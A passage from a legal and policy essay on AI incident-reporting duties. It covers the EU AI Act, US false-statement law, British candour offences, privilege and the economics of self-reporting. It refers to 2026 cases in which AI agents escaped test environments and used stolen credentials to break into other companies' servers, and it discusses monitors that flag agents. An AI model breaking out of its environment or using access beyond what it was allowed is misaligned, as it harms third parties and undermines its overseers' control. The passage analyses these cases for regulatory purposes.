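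- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, does. A first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Wei and Heim recommend this kind of phased reporting.

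Article 73, the Act's more detailed rule on incidents, applies instead to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 has little effect until then. The AI Office still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

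Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times what an American state could impose for a single violation. Developers face the same maximum if they intentionally or negligently answer a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This rule is stricter than the American ones because leaving something out is enough to break it. But it applies only when the Commission has asked for information, so a developer that volunteers a notification with something important missing has not broken it, though it might be in breach of Article 55.

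### The dispute over Hugging Face in the EU

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This is plausible because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to compromise another company's servers, which could reasonably count as serious harm to property, although the Act does not specify how much damage is serious. If an agent escaped in the same way but did no damage, the escape would not be a serious incident under the Act.

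For the same reason, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office. Neither attempting to exploit a flaw nor downloading public information is one of the listed harms. That would change if the attempt did damage that is not yet known.

‘AI must remain under human direction’ (Constantin, 2026) reports a more general objection from lawyers, that the Act exempts research and so may not cover models that escape during testing. Article 2 excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market. If that exclusion covers whatever a model does during a test, including breaking into somebody else's network, the EU's reporting duty would not apply to most of the incidents of 2026.

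There are decent replies to this objection. The Act's preamble calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and much of a model's development happens before its release. A preamble cannot override an article, but courts use it to interpret one. The objection may also be weaker on the facts. According to KQED, OpenAI attributed the break-in to a group of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". That wording suggests that Sol was already available to some customers, in which case the exemption would be a poor fit for at least one of the models involved.

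The AI Office has so far requested information but has not brought a case. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

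There was no sign by 6 December that the Commission had opened formal proceedings, though press reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), have called the matter an investigation. The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first cases could open in December or slip into January.

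OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. It is therefore uncertain whether the Commission can now fine OpenAI for how it handled reporting at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if either company gave misleading answers to the Commission's August requests.

### Lying to federal agencies

American federal law makes it a crime to lie about an AI incident, at least to federal officials. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if the statement is unsworn and voluntary. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. When Anthropic briefed the White House about its models' unintended actions, a deliberate lie about an important fact could have been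 a felony.

Section 1001 also covers anyone who "conceals, or covers up" a material fact by a trick, scheme or device. Courts have held that silence is criminal under this provision only if the law required the person to speak, so it is not a general ban on hiding incidents. The leading example is the case of David Safavian, a federal official who asked his agency's ethics office about a golf trip with a lobbyist and did not mention that he had been helping the lobbyist with matters involving the agency. A jury convicted him of concealment, but in 2008 a federal appeals court in Washington overturned the concealment convictions because no specific rule had required him to disclose the information. The court also rejected the idea that a person who starts answering a question must volunteer everything relevant.

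By that reasoning, a developer that tells the federal government nothing about an incident commits no crime under section 1001. A developer that volunteers an accurate account of an agent's escape, but omits that staff had switched off the alarm, probably commits no crime either. Under section 1001, saying nothing is therefore safer than volunteering an account.

Congress could change this without creating a new crime. If a federal statute required developers to report defined incidents, deliberately hiding one could fall under the concealment clause, although prosecutors would still have to prove a trick or scheme and a guilty state of mind. Hiding an incident from a state would not normally fall under the clause, because developers send those reports to state offices. But all three state laws allow the state to accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule instead. A developer that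 chose this option would report to a federal agency, and lying in that report could lead to prison.

No such federal rule exists yet. Under practices published by NIST, the NSA and CISA, the Hugging Face break-in would count as a control incident, but developers can lawfully ignore this guidance. The White House has also relied on voluntary commitments. In December 2026 it said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments probably do not create the kind of specific legal duty that was missing in Safavian's case. Declining an informal request from Congress is not a crime either, and Mission Local reports that members have asked OpenAI for key records of the hack "to little avail".

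### Proposals for new laws

Bills in the US Senate have tended to favour information-gathering and civil penalties. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, from Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have set up a public database of incidents that companies reported voluntarily. It lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. It would require developers of advanced models to join a federal testing programme and give it information on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a civil penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would create a federal duty to answer questions, and section 1001 would apply to the answers, but hiding an incident would not in itself become a crime under the bill.

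OpenAI now also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a chance to pass one early in 2027, when a new Congress arrives. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for governments to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

Australia's government has accepted a review's recommendation to develop options for a failure-to-prevent offence, which is still well short of a bill. An offence of this type makes a company guilty if it lacked adequate procedures to stop a specified wrong, and Britain already has such offences for bribery and fraud. The effect on reporting would depend on which wrong the Australian offence specified. If it were harm caused by an AI system, a developer that disclosed a harmful incident could be giving prosecutors evidence against itself, so the offence might discourage honest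 reports. If it were the filing of false reports, the company would have a reason to check what its staff told the authorities.

In Britain, two parliamentary committees have pressed for legislation. One called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on gaps in the law two months later. Ministers do not have to accept either committee's recommendations. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that he wants international principles agreed before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An MP asked about a duty of candour for AI developers in November 2025 but got no commitment to one.

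The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime in Britain for companies behind self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information or give false safety information. This offence is missing elsewhere, and British law applies it only to this use of AI. The Act places no such duty on companies that develop general-purpose models, and the Hillsborough Law's proposed offences are aimed at public authorities and officials.

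## How a criminal candour offence is built

Section 24 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers false and withheld safety information, is the closest existing model for a criminal duty on AI developers. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), which describe the bill known as the Hillsborough Law as it left the House of Commons in July, set out one offence of failing to be candid with an inquiry and another of misleading the public. Neither offence covers an honest mistake, whereas section 24 sometimes does.

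| | Automated Vehicles Act, section 24 | Hillsborough Law, clause 5 | Hillsborough Law, clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that run, or apply to run, self-driving vehicles; anyone who tampers with their records | Public authorities and officials, and some private bodies | Public authorities and officials |
| Trigger | Giving the government safety information, or a legal requirement to give it | An inquiry or inquest | An act that misleads the public, or risks doing so |
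| Recipient | The transport secretary | The person leading the inquiry | The public |
| State of mind | None for false or missing information; intent for tampering | Intent to impede the inquiry, or sometimes recklessness | Intent or recklessness, in a seriously improper act |
| Defence or exemption | All reasonable precautions and due diligence, except for tampering | Exemptions for legally privileged and some secret material | Reasonable excuse; necessary military or intelligence work |
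| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 2 years | 2 years |

### The self-driving vehicle offences

The Automated Vehicles Act binds companies responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, and companies that oversee journeys with nobody on board to take over. Section 24 contains three offences:

- **False information.** The company gives the transport secretary information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety. It makes no difference whether the government asked for it.
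- **Withheld information.** The company fails to provide safety information that a regulation or a formal notice requires.
- **Destroyed information.** Any person, including a junior employee, destroys, suppresses or alters information that the company has to provide, intending to keep accurate information from the government.

Information is relevant to safety if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The test doesn't require an injury, so a near miss can count.

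The word "misleading" also covers some reports that are literally true. Under an AI version of section 24, reporting only that the agent in the invented case "briefly contacted an external server" would probably be an offence. An accurate account of the escape that left out the switched-off alarm would probably be an offence too, although section 1001 in America probably allows that omission.

The withholding offence is narrower because it applies only to information that another rule requires the company to provide. If that rule sets a deadline, a late report is also an offence, since the company has not provided the information "as required". The offence of destroying information is similarly limited, because a company that never kept a log has destroyed nothing. A developer could therefore respond to the threat of prosecution by recording less, and would be safe unless another rule required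 it to keep records. A separate offence in section 20 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers companies that ignore an information notice or answer it falsely.

Prosecutors have to prove that information was false or missing, but not that anybody meant to deceive or even knew that something was wrong. (The American TREAD Act's offence for carmakers does require an intent to mislead.) The company then has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A developer might do this by showing that a second team had checked the report against the logs, and that the logs had failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

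Putting this burden on the company is reasonable because the company holds nearly all the evidence of what it checked. But the rule could let a court convict an honest company that had checked badly, which weakens the usual reassurance that honest people have nothing to fear from a candour offence.

Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds an aggravated offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, for cases that end in death or serious injury. Prosecutors must prove that the company withheld information or gave false information. They must also show that a proper report would have disclosed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind later killed or seriously injured someone. They don't have to prove that the government would have acted on the warning. An AI developer would face the equivalent charge if it hid that its agents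 could escape from a test environment, and an agent later escaped in the same way and disabled a hospital's computers, killing a patient.

A company cannot go to prison, so the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes individuals liable. Under section 26, the person a company has nominated to be responsible for its information can also be guilty of the company's offence, but has a due diligence defence. Under section 27, a senior manager is guilty if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it. Connivance roughly means knowing about the offence and letting it happen.

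### Why the Law Commissions proposed the offences

The Act follows a three-year review, as Gardner notes in *Automated Vehicles Act*. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, conducted it jointly and reported in January 2022. They proposed that the person in the driving seat should no longer be criminally liable for how a car drives itself. Responsibility would pass to the company behind the system. The government would rely largely on that company's own safety case and data to decide whether the system was safe enough, so the rest of the regulation would achieve little if these were false.

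The Commissions preferred regulators to deal with ordinary safety failings through improvement notices, fines and, if necessary, the loss of authorisation, so that companies could learn from mistakes without the threat of a criminal trial. They kept the criminal law for serious wrongs such as misleading the regulator about safety. This is the same division that just culture policies make between error and concealment, although the due diligence test makes it less clear.

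Their first argument applies well to AI developers, since nearly everything governments know about an incident comes from the developer. But section 24 also relies on a licensing system that general-purpose AI does not have. A company that wants to run self-driving vehicles in Britain must apply to the government, which can make reporting a condition of approval. A law for AI developers would need another way to define who it covers, perhaps by computing power and revenue, as SB 53 does, and would have to specify directly what they must report.

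The offence would also have to deal with outside testers, who ran the tests in the Epoch AI and Gemini cases. An offence limited to developers would not have covered anything those testers hid.

The offences have been enacted but do not appear to be in force. Neither section took effect when the Act received royal assent in May 2024, and the government has been aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. There are therefore no prosecutions to show whether section 24 makes companies more honest.

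### What the Hillsborough Law would punish

Andy Burnham, now the prime minister, introduced the first version of the Hillsborough Law as an ordinary MP. It lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2017 election, and Labour promised a new one in its 2024 manifesto.

The bill's duty of candour begins when there is an inquiry or a coroner's investigation. An authority or official with grounds to believe that they have relevant information must notify whoever is leading it, without waiting for a request. The inquiry can then issue a written direction, which requires the recipient to give all the help it reasonably can, including pointing out the most significant information and correcting its own earlier errors. The recipient must act quickly and without favouring its own position. It does not have to search its files just in case an inquiry might be interested.

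Clause 5 makes it a crime to fail in this duty, but the two stages have different mental elements. Failing to notify an inquiry is criminal only if the person intended to impede it. Once there is a direction, recklessness is enough, so someone who saw that an evasive answer might impede the inquiry and gave it anyway could be guilty. This would work poorly for AI incidents, because the usual difficulty is that nobody outside the developer knows there is anything to ask about, and the offence is hardest to prove at that stage.

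Misleading the public, under clause 12, is harder still to prove. The act must involve significant or repeated dishonesty on a matter of significant public concern, depart significantly from what the job properly requires, and cause harm or have the potential to. The jury must also decide that a reasonable person would consider it seriously improper. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a hospital chief executive who tells staff to lie to the press about a major incident. The minister defended this threshold in committee, saying that "criminal sanctions should be reserved for the most serious cases", and added that harm includes distress and economic loss (Parallel Parliament, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2025). On what is publicly known, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach would fall far short of this offence even if OpenAI were a public body,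 because it went to an agency rather than the public and nobody has shown that it was dishonest.

The duty of candour binds a private company if it had a legal responsibility for health and safety in connection with the incident. It also binds a company that had a direct contract to provide a service to a public authority, if that service had a significant impact on the public. The government's example resembles the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local post offices. In a similar case, the software supplier could owe the duty. Private companies that carry out public functions count as public authorities, but only for those functions.

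An AI developer that sold a model to a government department could therefore have to be candid with an inquiry into harm the model did, but a developer whose agent broke into the department's computers would probably have no such duty. The Medicare case was of the second kind, because the agent was doing research for OpenAI, not providing a service to Medicare. Even a contractor has no duty under the bill unless there is an inquiry, though ministers can extend the duty to other investigations, including regulatory ones. Vaz writes in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* that the government plans to do this for serious health and safety investigations, among others.

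The bill also limits prosecutions for conduct outside the UK to British nationals, people who habitually live in Britain, and bodies incorporated there. If a developer is based in California, its British subsidiary could be prosecuted, but most of the staff who investigate an incident and draft the report could not. Section 24 may be less limited by location, since it applies to information that a company provides to a British minister in order to do business in Britain.

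One of the bill's compromises could be useful for AI. A dispute about spies delayed the bill in the Commons. Lawless reports that the dispute ended with the intelligence services covered by the duty but given a "secure process" for sensitive disclosures. Intelligence staff pass secret information to the head of their agency, who must then give it to the inquiry or apply for restrictions on its disclosure. An AI incident report may describe an unfixed software flaw, and a similar process would let a developer disclose it without helping attackers.

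The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still showed it before the House of Lords on 26 November. The bill exempts MPs and peers acting as legislators. ExecProsec's campaign page, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of a vote on that exemption.

### An alert that nobody reads

Offences that require knowledge or intent are awkward to apply to a company, which has no mind. Courts attribute to it the knowledge and intent of certain people, and countries differ on which people count. English courts traditionally counted only the few senior people who were its "directing mind and will", a rule the House of Lords applied in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). Parliament began to widen this rule in 2023, when it made companies liable for economic crimes committed by senior managers. American federal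 courts count almost any employee who was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

Suppose a developer runs a monitoring model over its agents' logs. The monitor flags an agent for using somebody else's password. The alert joins a queue of 4,000, and no employee opens it. Six weeks later, the developer tells the government that it had no incidents that quarter.

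If the offence requires knowledge, the developer is probably not guilty, because no person knew. Judges have rarely had to decide whether a computer's output can itself count as knowledge. The nearest well-known ruling is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore dispute over trades that two programs made at absurd prices. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach works for a fixed trading program, but the people who built a monitoring model knew nothing about the events of this particular Saturday.

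Prosecutors could argue wilful blindness, which courts treat as knowledge. In America this generally means that someone believed there was a high probability of a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who ordered staff to stop opening alerts before a product launch might meet that test. Leaving alerts unopened merely because of a staff shortage would not.

The developer's statement was false, and under a rule like section 24 it does not matter what anyone knew. The case would depend on whether the developer showed due diligence in how it managed the queue. It would have a decent defence if staff opened every serious alert within a day and the monitor had wrongly scored this one as trivial. It would have almost no defence if it had bought the monitor to reassure customers and assigned nobody to read the results.

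The same case exposes a gap in reporting deadlines, because an unread alert arguably does not trigger them in California, New York or Illinois. American health-privacy rules address this problem for data breaches by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. An AI law could go further and treat any automated alert above a set severity as discovered after, say, three days.

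This matters more as developers have AI read their logs, as Anthropic did when it widened its search for break-ins. But a rule that penalised developers for unread alerts without requiring monitoring would favour those with no monitor. The monitoring requirement that OpenAI proposed to California would remove that advantage.

### An executive who signs in good faith

Suppose three engineers know that an agent copied a file from another company's server. The vice-president who signs the report does not know this, and the report states that the agent copied nothing.

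Under a version of section 24, the developer has given false information. Its due diligence defence looks weak, because it could have learned the truth by asking the engineers. If the vice-president is the nominated individual, she has to prove that she took proper care, for example by asking the investigating team in writing whether the draft was complete. If she is simply a senior manager, she did not consent to an offence she knew nothing about. The engineers are guilty only if they destroyed, altered or suppressed information to keep it from the government. It is unclear whether keeping quiet in a meeting counts as "suppressing" information.

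In America, much depends on why the person who made the false statement didn't know it was false. If an engineer deliberately gave her a false draft, federal law treats him as though he had made the statement himself, and the company is probably guilty too if he was partly trying to protect it. The case is different if the engineers never saw the report, because she believed the statement and nobody who knew the truth made it.

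American prosecutors have sometimes filled that gap by adding together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a jury convicted a bank of failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Different employees may each have known only part of what made the withdrawals reportable. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew. Later courts have been reluctant to combine what different employees knew or intended to establish an intent to deceive. Collective knowledge therefore helps prosecutors more in proving that a company knew of a reportable event than in proving that it lied about one.

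One response is to hold the person at the top responsible regardless. When MPs examined the Hillsborough Law, Liverpool MP Ian Byrne spoke to an amendment that would have made the chief executive responsible for any statement in an authority's name (Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2025)). The official notes to the July text describe no such rule. Directors and managers are liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it. An inquiry that issues a direction to an organisation must normally also issue one to the person in charge, who must take all reasonable steps to make sure the organisation complies.

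American securities law combines the two ideas. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports and maintain controls that bring important information to their attention. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, and wilfully certifying one carries up to twenty. For AI incidents, a duty to ask is probably more useful than automatic guilt, because the vice-president can protect herself by finding the three engineers before she signs. If a false report made her guilty however carefully she had checked, she might refuse to sign anything or insist on months of investigation first.

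### Self-incrimination

A withholding offence can force an engineer who has committed a crime to choose between confessing and committing a second crime by not reporting the first. The privilege against self-incrimination exists to prevent this unfair choice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the proposal for a Hillsborough Law* (2024) discusses how to protect this privilege under a duty of candour.

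In the United States the privilege comes from the Fifth Amendment, and it belongs only to individuals. The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell, the president of two small companies, argued that he could refuse to hand over their records because doing so would incriminate him. The court ruled five to four that he had to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf. Prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally handed them over, but they could use the records' contents, even against him.

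An American law could therefore require an AI developer to hand over its logs and file incident reports, even if they incriminated the company. Individual employees could still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the company cannot refuse to answer on that ground and must find someone who can speak for it without that risk. The safest choice is someone who had no part in the incident, but that person is also likely to know least about it.

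A duty on individual engineers would be more vulnerable to challenge, but it might survive. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and leave their name and address. But no opinion commanded a majority, and a name and address reveal much less than an account of what went wrong.

European human rights law focuses on how prosecutors use compelled answers. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the law had required Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of Guinness, to answer government inspectors' questions about an unlawful scheme to support the company's share price during a takeover. Prosecutors later read the transcripts to the jury over three days, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this made his trial unfair. The court distinguished his answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's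 will, such as documents seized under a warrant. An AI agent's logs would presumably be treated like those documents, while an explanation that the law forced an engineer to write would be closer to Saunders's answers.

Companies have more protection against self-incrimination in Europe than in America. English law extends the privilege to them. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but could not force it to admit the breach that the Commission had to prove. If the same principle applies under the AI Act, the AI Office can make OpenAI explain what its agents did at Hugging Face but cannot make it admit that it broke the reporting rules.

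The privilege against self-incrimination does not protect false statements. In *Allen v. United Kingdom* (2002), the Strasbourg court rejected a British taxpayer's complaint because his false declaration to the authorities was itself the offence. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that even a bare false denial of guilt can violate section 1001. A false-information offence therefore raises few self-incrimination problems, but a withholding offence needs more careful drafting.

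Legislators can limit the problem by placing the duty on the company and barring prosecutors from using an individual's compelled report against that individual, except in a case about lying. Britain's attorney general made a similar promise in 2020 to witnesses at the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, after several people involved in refurbishing the building had indicated that they might refuse to answer questions. Under that promise, prosecutors would not use witnesses' oral evidence against them. A safe harbour for prompt reports would protect people similarly.

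For now, the conflict should rarely arise in AI incidents. Hacking laws generally require a person to intend the intrusion, and the staff who left a test environment open to the internet did not intend one. The conflict would become more common if governments created new crimes of failing to prevent harm by AI, as Australia is considering.

### What a company's lawyers can keep back

In England, legal professional privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers secret, so that they can ask for advice frankly. It also covers documents prepared mainly for litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect, including some from outside experts. The Hillsborough Law would preserve this privilege, according to the Ministry of Justice notes. American law has comparable rules.

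Attorney-client privilege protects communications, but not the facts in them. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that tax investigators could not demand records of what employees had told a company's lawyers during an internal inquiry, but could question the same employees about what had happened. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over its lawyer's opinion on whether a break-in was reportable, but it can't withhold the agent's logs by sending the lawyer a copy, or claim that the break-in is privileged.

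The harder cases involve the company's own investigation, which is often the best account of an incident. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, an American bank, a security firm investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. A court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for ordinary business reasons anyway. English judges have sometimes been more willing to let companies keep such material confidential. In a 2018 case between the Serious Fraud Office and ENRC, a mining company, the Court of Appeal held that interview notes from an internal investigation were privileged because the company reasonably expected a prosecution.

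The ENRC ruling suggests that a candour offence in England could help developers keep the results of their investigations private. The more realistic the threat of prosecution, the more easily a developer can argue that it investigated to prepare for one. The Capital One ruling gives lawyers a reason to ask investigators for a spoken briefing instead of a written report. A law can reduce both problems by requiring developers to report specific facts, such as which systems the agent entered and what it copied, even if they withhold documents.

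Legal privilege is narrower in the EU, where the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. If courts apply the same rule under the AI Act, investigators could obtain an email in which a developer's in-house lawyer advised against notifying the AI Office.

A candour offence would also narrow legal privilege, which in both England and America does not protect communications made to further a crime or fraud. An executive can usually ask a lawyer in confidence how to keep an incident quiet when hiding it is lawful. If hiding it were a crime, prosecutors could ask a court to order disclosure of that conversation. The executive could still ask in confidence whether the law required a report.

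## When a company gains by reporting

A company that only counts costs will report an incident when reporting is cheaper than risking discovery. Four quantities decide which is cheaper:

- R is the total cost of an incident that the company reports, including fines, lawsuits, lost customers and delayed products.
- L is the total cost if the incident comes to light without a report. It is usually higher than R, because the damage has had longer to spread and customers resent the silence.
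- C is the added legal penalty for concealment.
- p is the detection probability.

Silence costs L + C if the incident comes out and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it costs p(L + C). The company gains by reporting when

R < p(L + C)

This applies the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which a punishment's deterrent effect depends on both its size and the chance of receiving it.

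Suppose R is $100 million and L is $150 million. The table gives the concealment penalty above which reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

| Detection probability | Concealment penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $850 million |
| 1 in 5 | $350 million |
| 1 in 3 | $150 million |
| 1 in 2 | $50 million |
| 2 in 3 | Nothing |

With no concealment penalty, this company reports if p is above 66.7%. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, it reports if p is above 66.2%. The penalty therefore changes the decision only if the company's estimate of p falls in that gap of less than half a percentage point. A penalty of $600 million would lower the threshold to about 13%.

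Nobody has measured p for AI incidents. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of corporate frauds at large listed companies are ever detected. At that rate, the penalty in this example would have to exceed $150 million.

Governments can also make reporting cheaper by waiving fines for companies that report, though they can't prevent the loss of customers. The condition above is the same as C > R/p − L, so when p is 0.1, each dollar cut from R reduces the necessary penalty by ten dollars. If $30 million of the $100 million were a fine, waiving it would reduce the necessary penalty from $850 million to $550 million.

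Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the theory of such discounts in 1994. People will confess if the penalty for confessing is slightly lower than what they could expect to pay, on average, by staying silent. Deterrence hardly changes because the expected punishment is almost the same, but the government spends less on finding offenders.

Larger penalty reductions for companies that report themselves can backfire by encouraging the original wrongdoing. In a model by Admati and colleagues, a company does something harmful because it is profitable, and the prospect of a lighter penalty for confessing can lead it to do more of it beforehand. American prosecutors have become generous with such reductions. According to Admati and colleagues, the Justice Department promised in May 2025 not to charge companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and put things right. A 2026 policy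 from federal prosecutors in Manhattan can spare companies that report their own fraud from prosecution, fines and forfeiture, even if senior leaders were involved or the press had already exposed it.

In Masaki Iwasaki's own model, described in *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, some leniency reduces crime because boards then investigate their managers, but beyond a certain point more leniency increases it. The AI incidents of 2026 were mostly accidents, so neither model fits them closely. But a developer chooses how much to spend on containing its agents, and it has less reason to spend if it faces almost no penalty for an escape it reports.

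### The decision to look

The analysis so far assumes that the company knows about its incident. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) point out in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that Kaplow and Shavell made the same assumption. But a developer with millions of unread agent logs first has to decide whether to read them.

Suppose an investigation has a 20% chance of finding something reportable, and p is 0.1 whether or not the company investigates. Without a concealment penalty, a company that finds an incident stays silent, at an average cost of 0.1 x $150 million, or $15 million. The average cost would be the same if the company had never found the incident, so investigating adds no legal cost. Investigating may also save money if the company finds a fault and fixes it before it does more damage. OpenAI and Anthropic were in roughly this position when they searched their records in 2026.

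Now add a penalty for knowing concealment that is large enough to force a report. A company that looks and finds an incident pays $100 million instead of $15 million. Before it starts, looking therefore has an expected cost of

0.2 x ($100 million − $15 million) = $17 million

on top of the staff time. A company that doesn't look has nothing to report and, because it knows nothing, commits no crime. The penalty has made reporting the cheaper choice for a company that knows about an incident, and ignorance the cheapest choice of all.

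A medium-sized penalty is worse still, because it discourages companies from looking for incidents without making them report the ones they find. If knowing concealment carries a $400 million penalty, a company that finds an incident still does better by staying silent, because silence has an expected cost of 0.1 x $550 million, or $55 million. That is $40 million more than the company would expect to pay if it had never found the incident, so looking has an expected cost of $8 million.

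The next table compares average costs, calculated before the company knows whether there is an incident. It leaves out the cost of the search and any benefit from fixing what the search finds.

| Penalty for concealment | Cost without looking | Cost of looking | If it finds an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | $3m | Stays silent |
| $400m, if the company knew | $3m | $11m | Stays silent |
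| $900m, if the company knew | $3m | $20m | Reports |
| $900m, whether or not it knew | $21m | $20m | Reports |

In the last row, the company no longer gains by staying ignorant, though only just. If a search cost more than $1 million, the company would again do better not to look, unless finding the fault was worth something to it.

In practice, investigating may also raise p, because it creates documents and witnesses. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of Coors, an American brewer, which reviewed its own emissions, found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol, and disclosed the results. Colorado's environmental agency then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

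If looking raised p from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example, a company that looked and kept quiet would face an average cost of $45 million per incident instead of $15 million. Looking would then have an expected cost of $6 million, even with no penalty for concealment. But the penalty needed to make a company that had looked report an incident would fall from $850 million to about $183 million. The paper trail that makes hiding a known incident riskier therefore also makes companies less willing to look.

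In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) identified a similar problem with making companies criminally liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its staff prevents some crimes but also uncovers others, for which prosecutors can then punish it. If that added risk of punishment is large enough, greater liability leads to less monitoring. Arlen nonetheless strongly favours keeping corporate criminal liability, and prosecuting the responsible officers too, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

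### Making ignorance expensive

The most direct solution is to require companies to look for incidents and to punish those that don't. In the example, the expected penalty for not looking has to exceed $17 million plus the cost of the search. If inspectors checked a quarter of developers each year and could reliably tell who had reviewed their logs, a penalty of about $70 million would cover the $17 million. That is far less than $850 million, because inspectors can detect a missing review much more easily than a hidden incident.

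The word "reliably" is the weak point, because a developer can meet a duty to look by running a quick automated search that is unlikely to find anything, and even a serious search can miss things, as Anthropic's first one did. The law would have to specify which logs the company must search and what it must look for, and let inspectors repeat part of the search.

Inspectors can do that only if the logs still exist, so a duty to investigate needs a duty to keep records. Preserving logs also prolongs the risk of discovery for years, since a later investigator, a new employee or a better search tool may find what the company missed or hid.

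Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that regulators can observe how hard a company has searched, and suggest using indirect signs. One is how the regulator discovered the violation. In their example, regulators detect 30% of violations by companies that investigated and 15% by companies that did not. When they catch a company that investigated, they have an incriminating internal document 70% of the time, against 20% for the others. The regulator therefore charges a small fine if it has such a document and a large one if it doesn't. With fines of one and a third times the harm and eight times the harm, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm they cause, so investigating no longer raises the bill. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums only balance at one and a third.)

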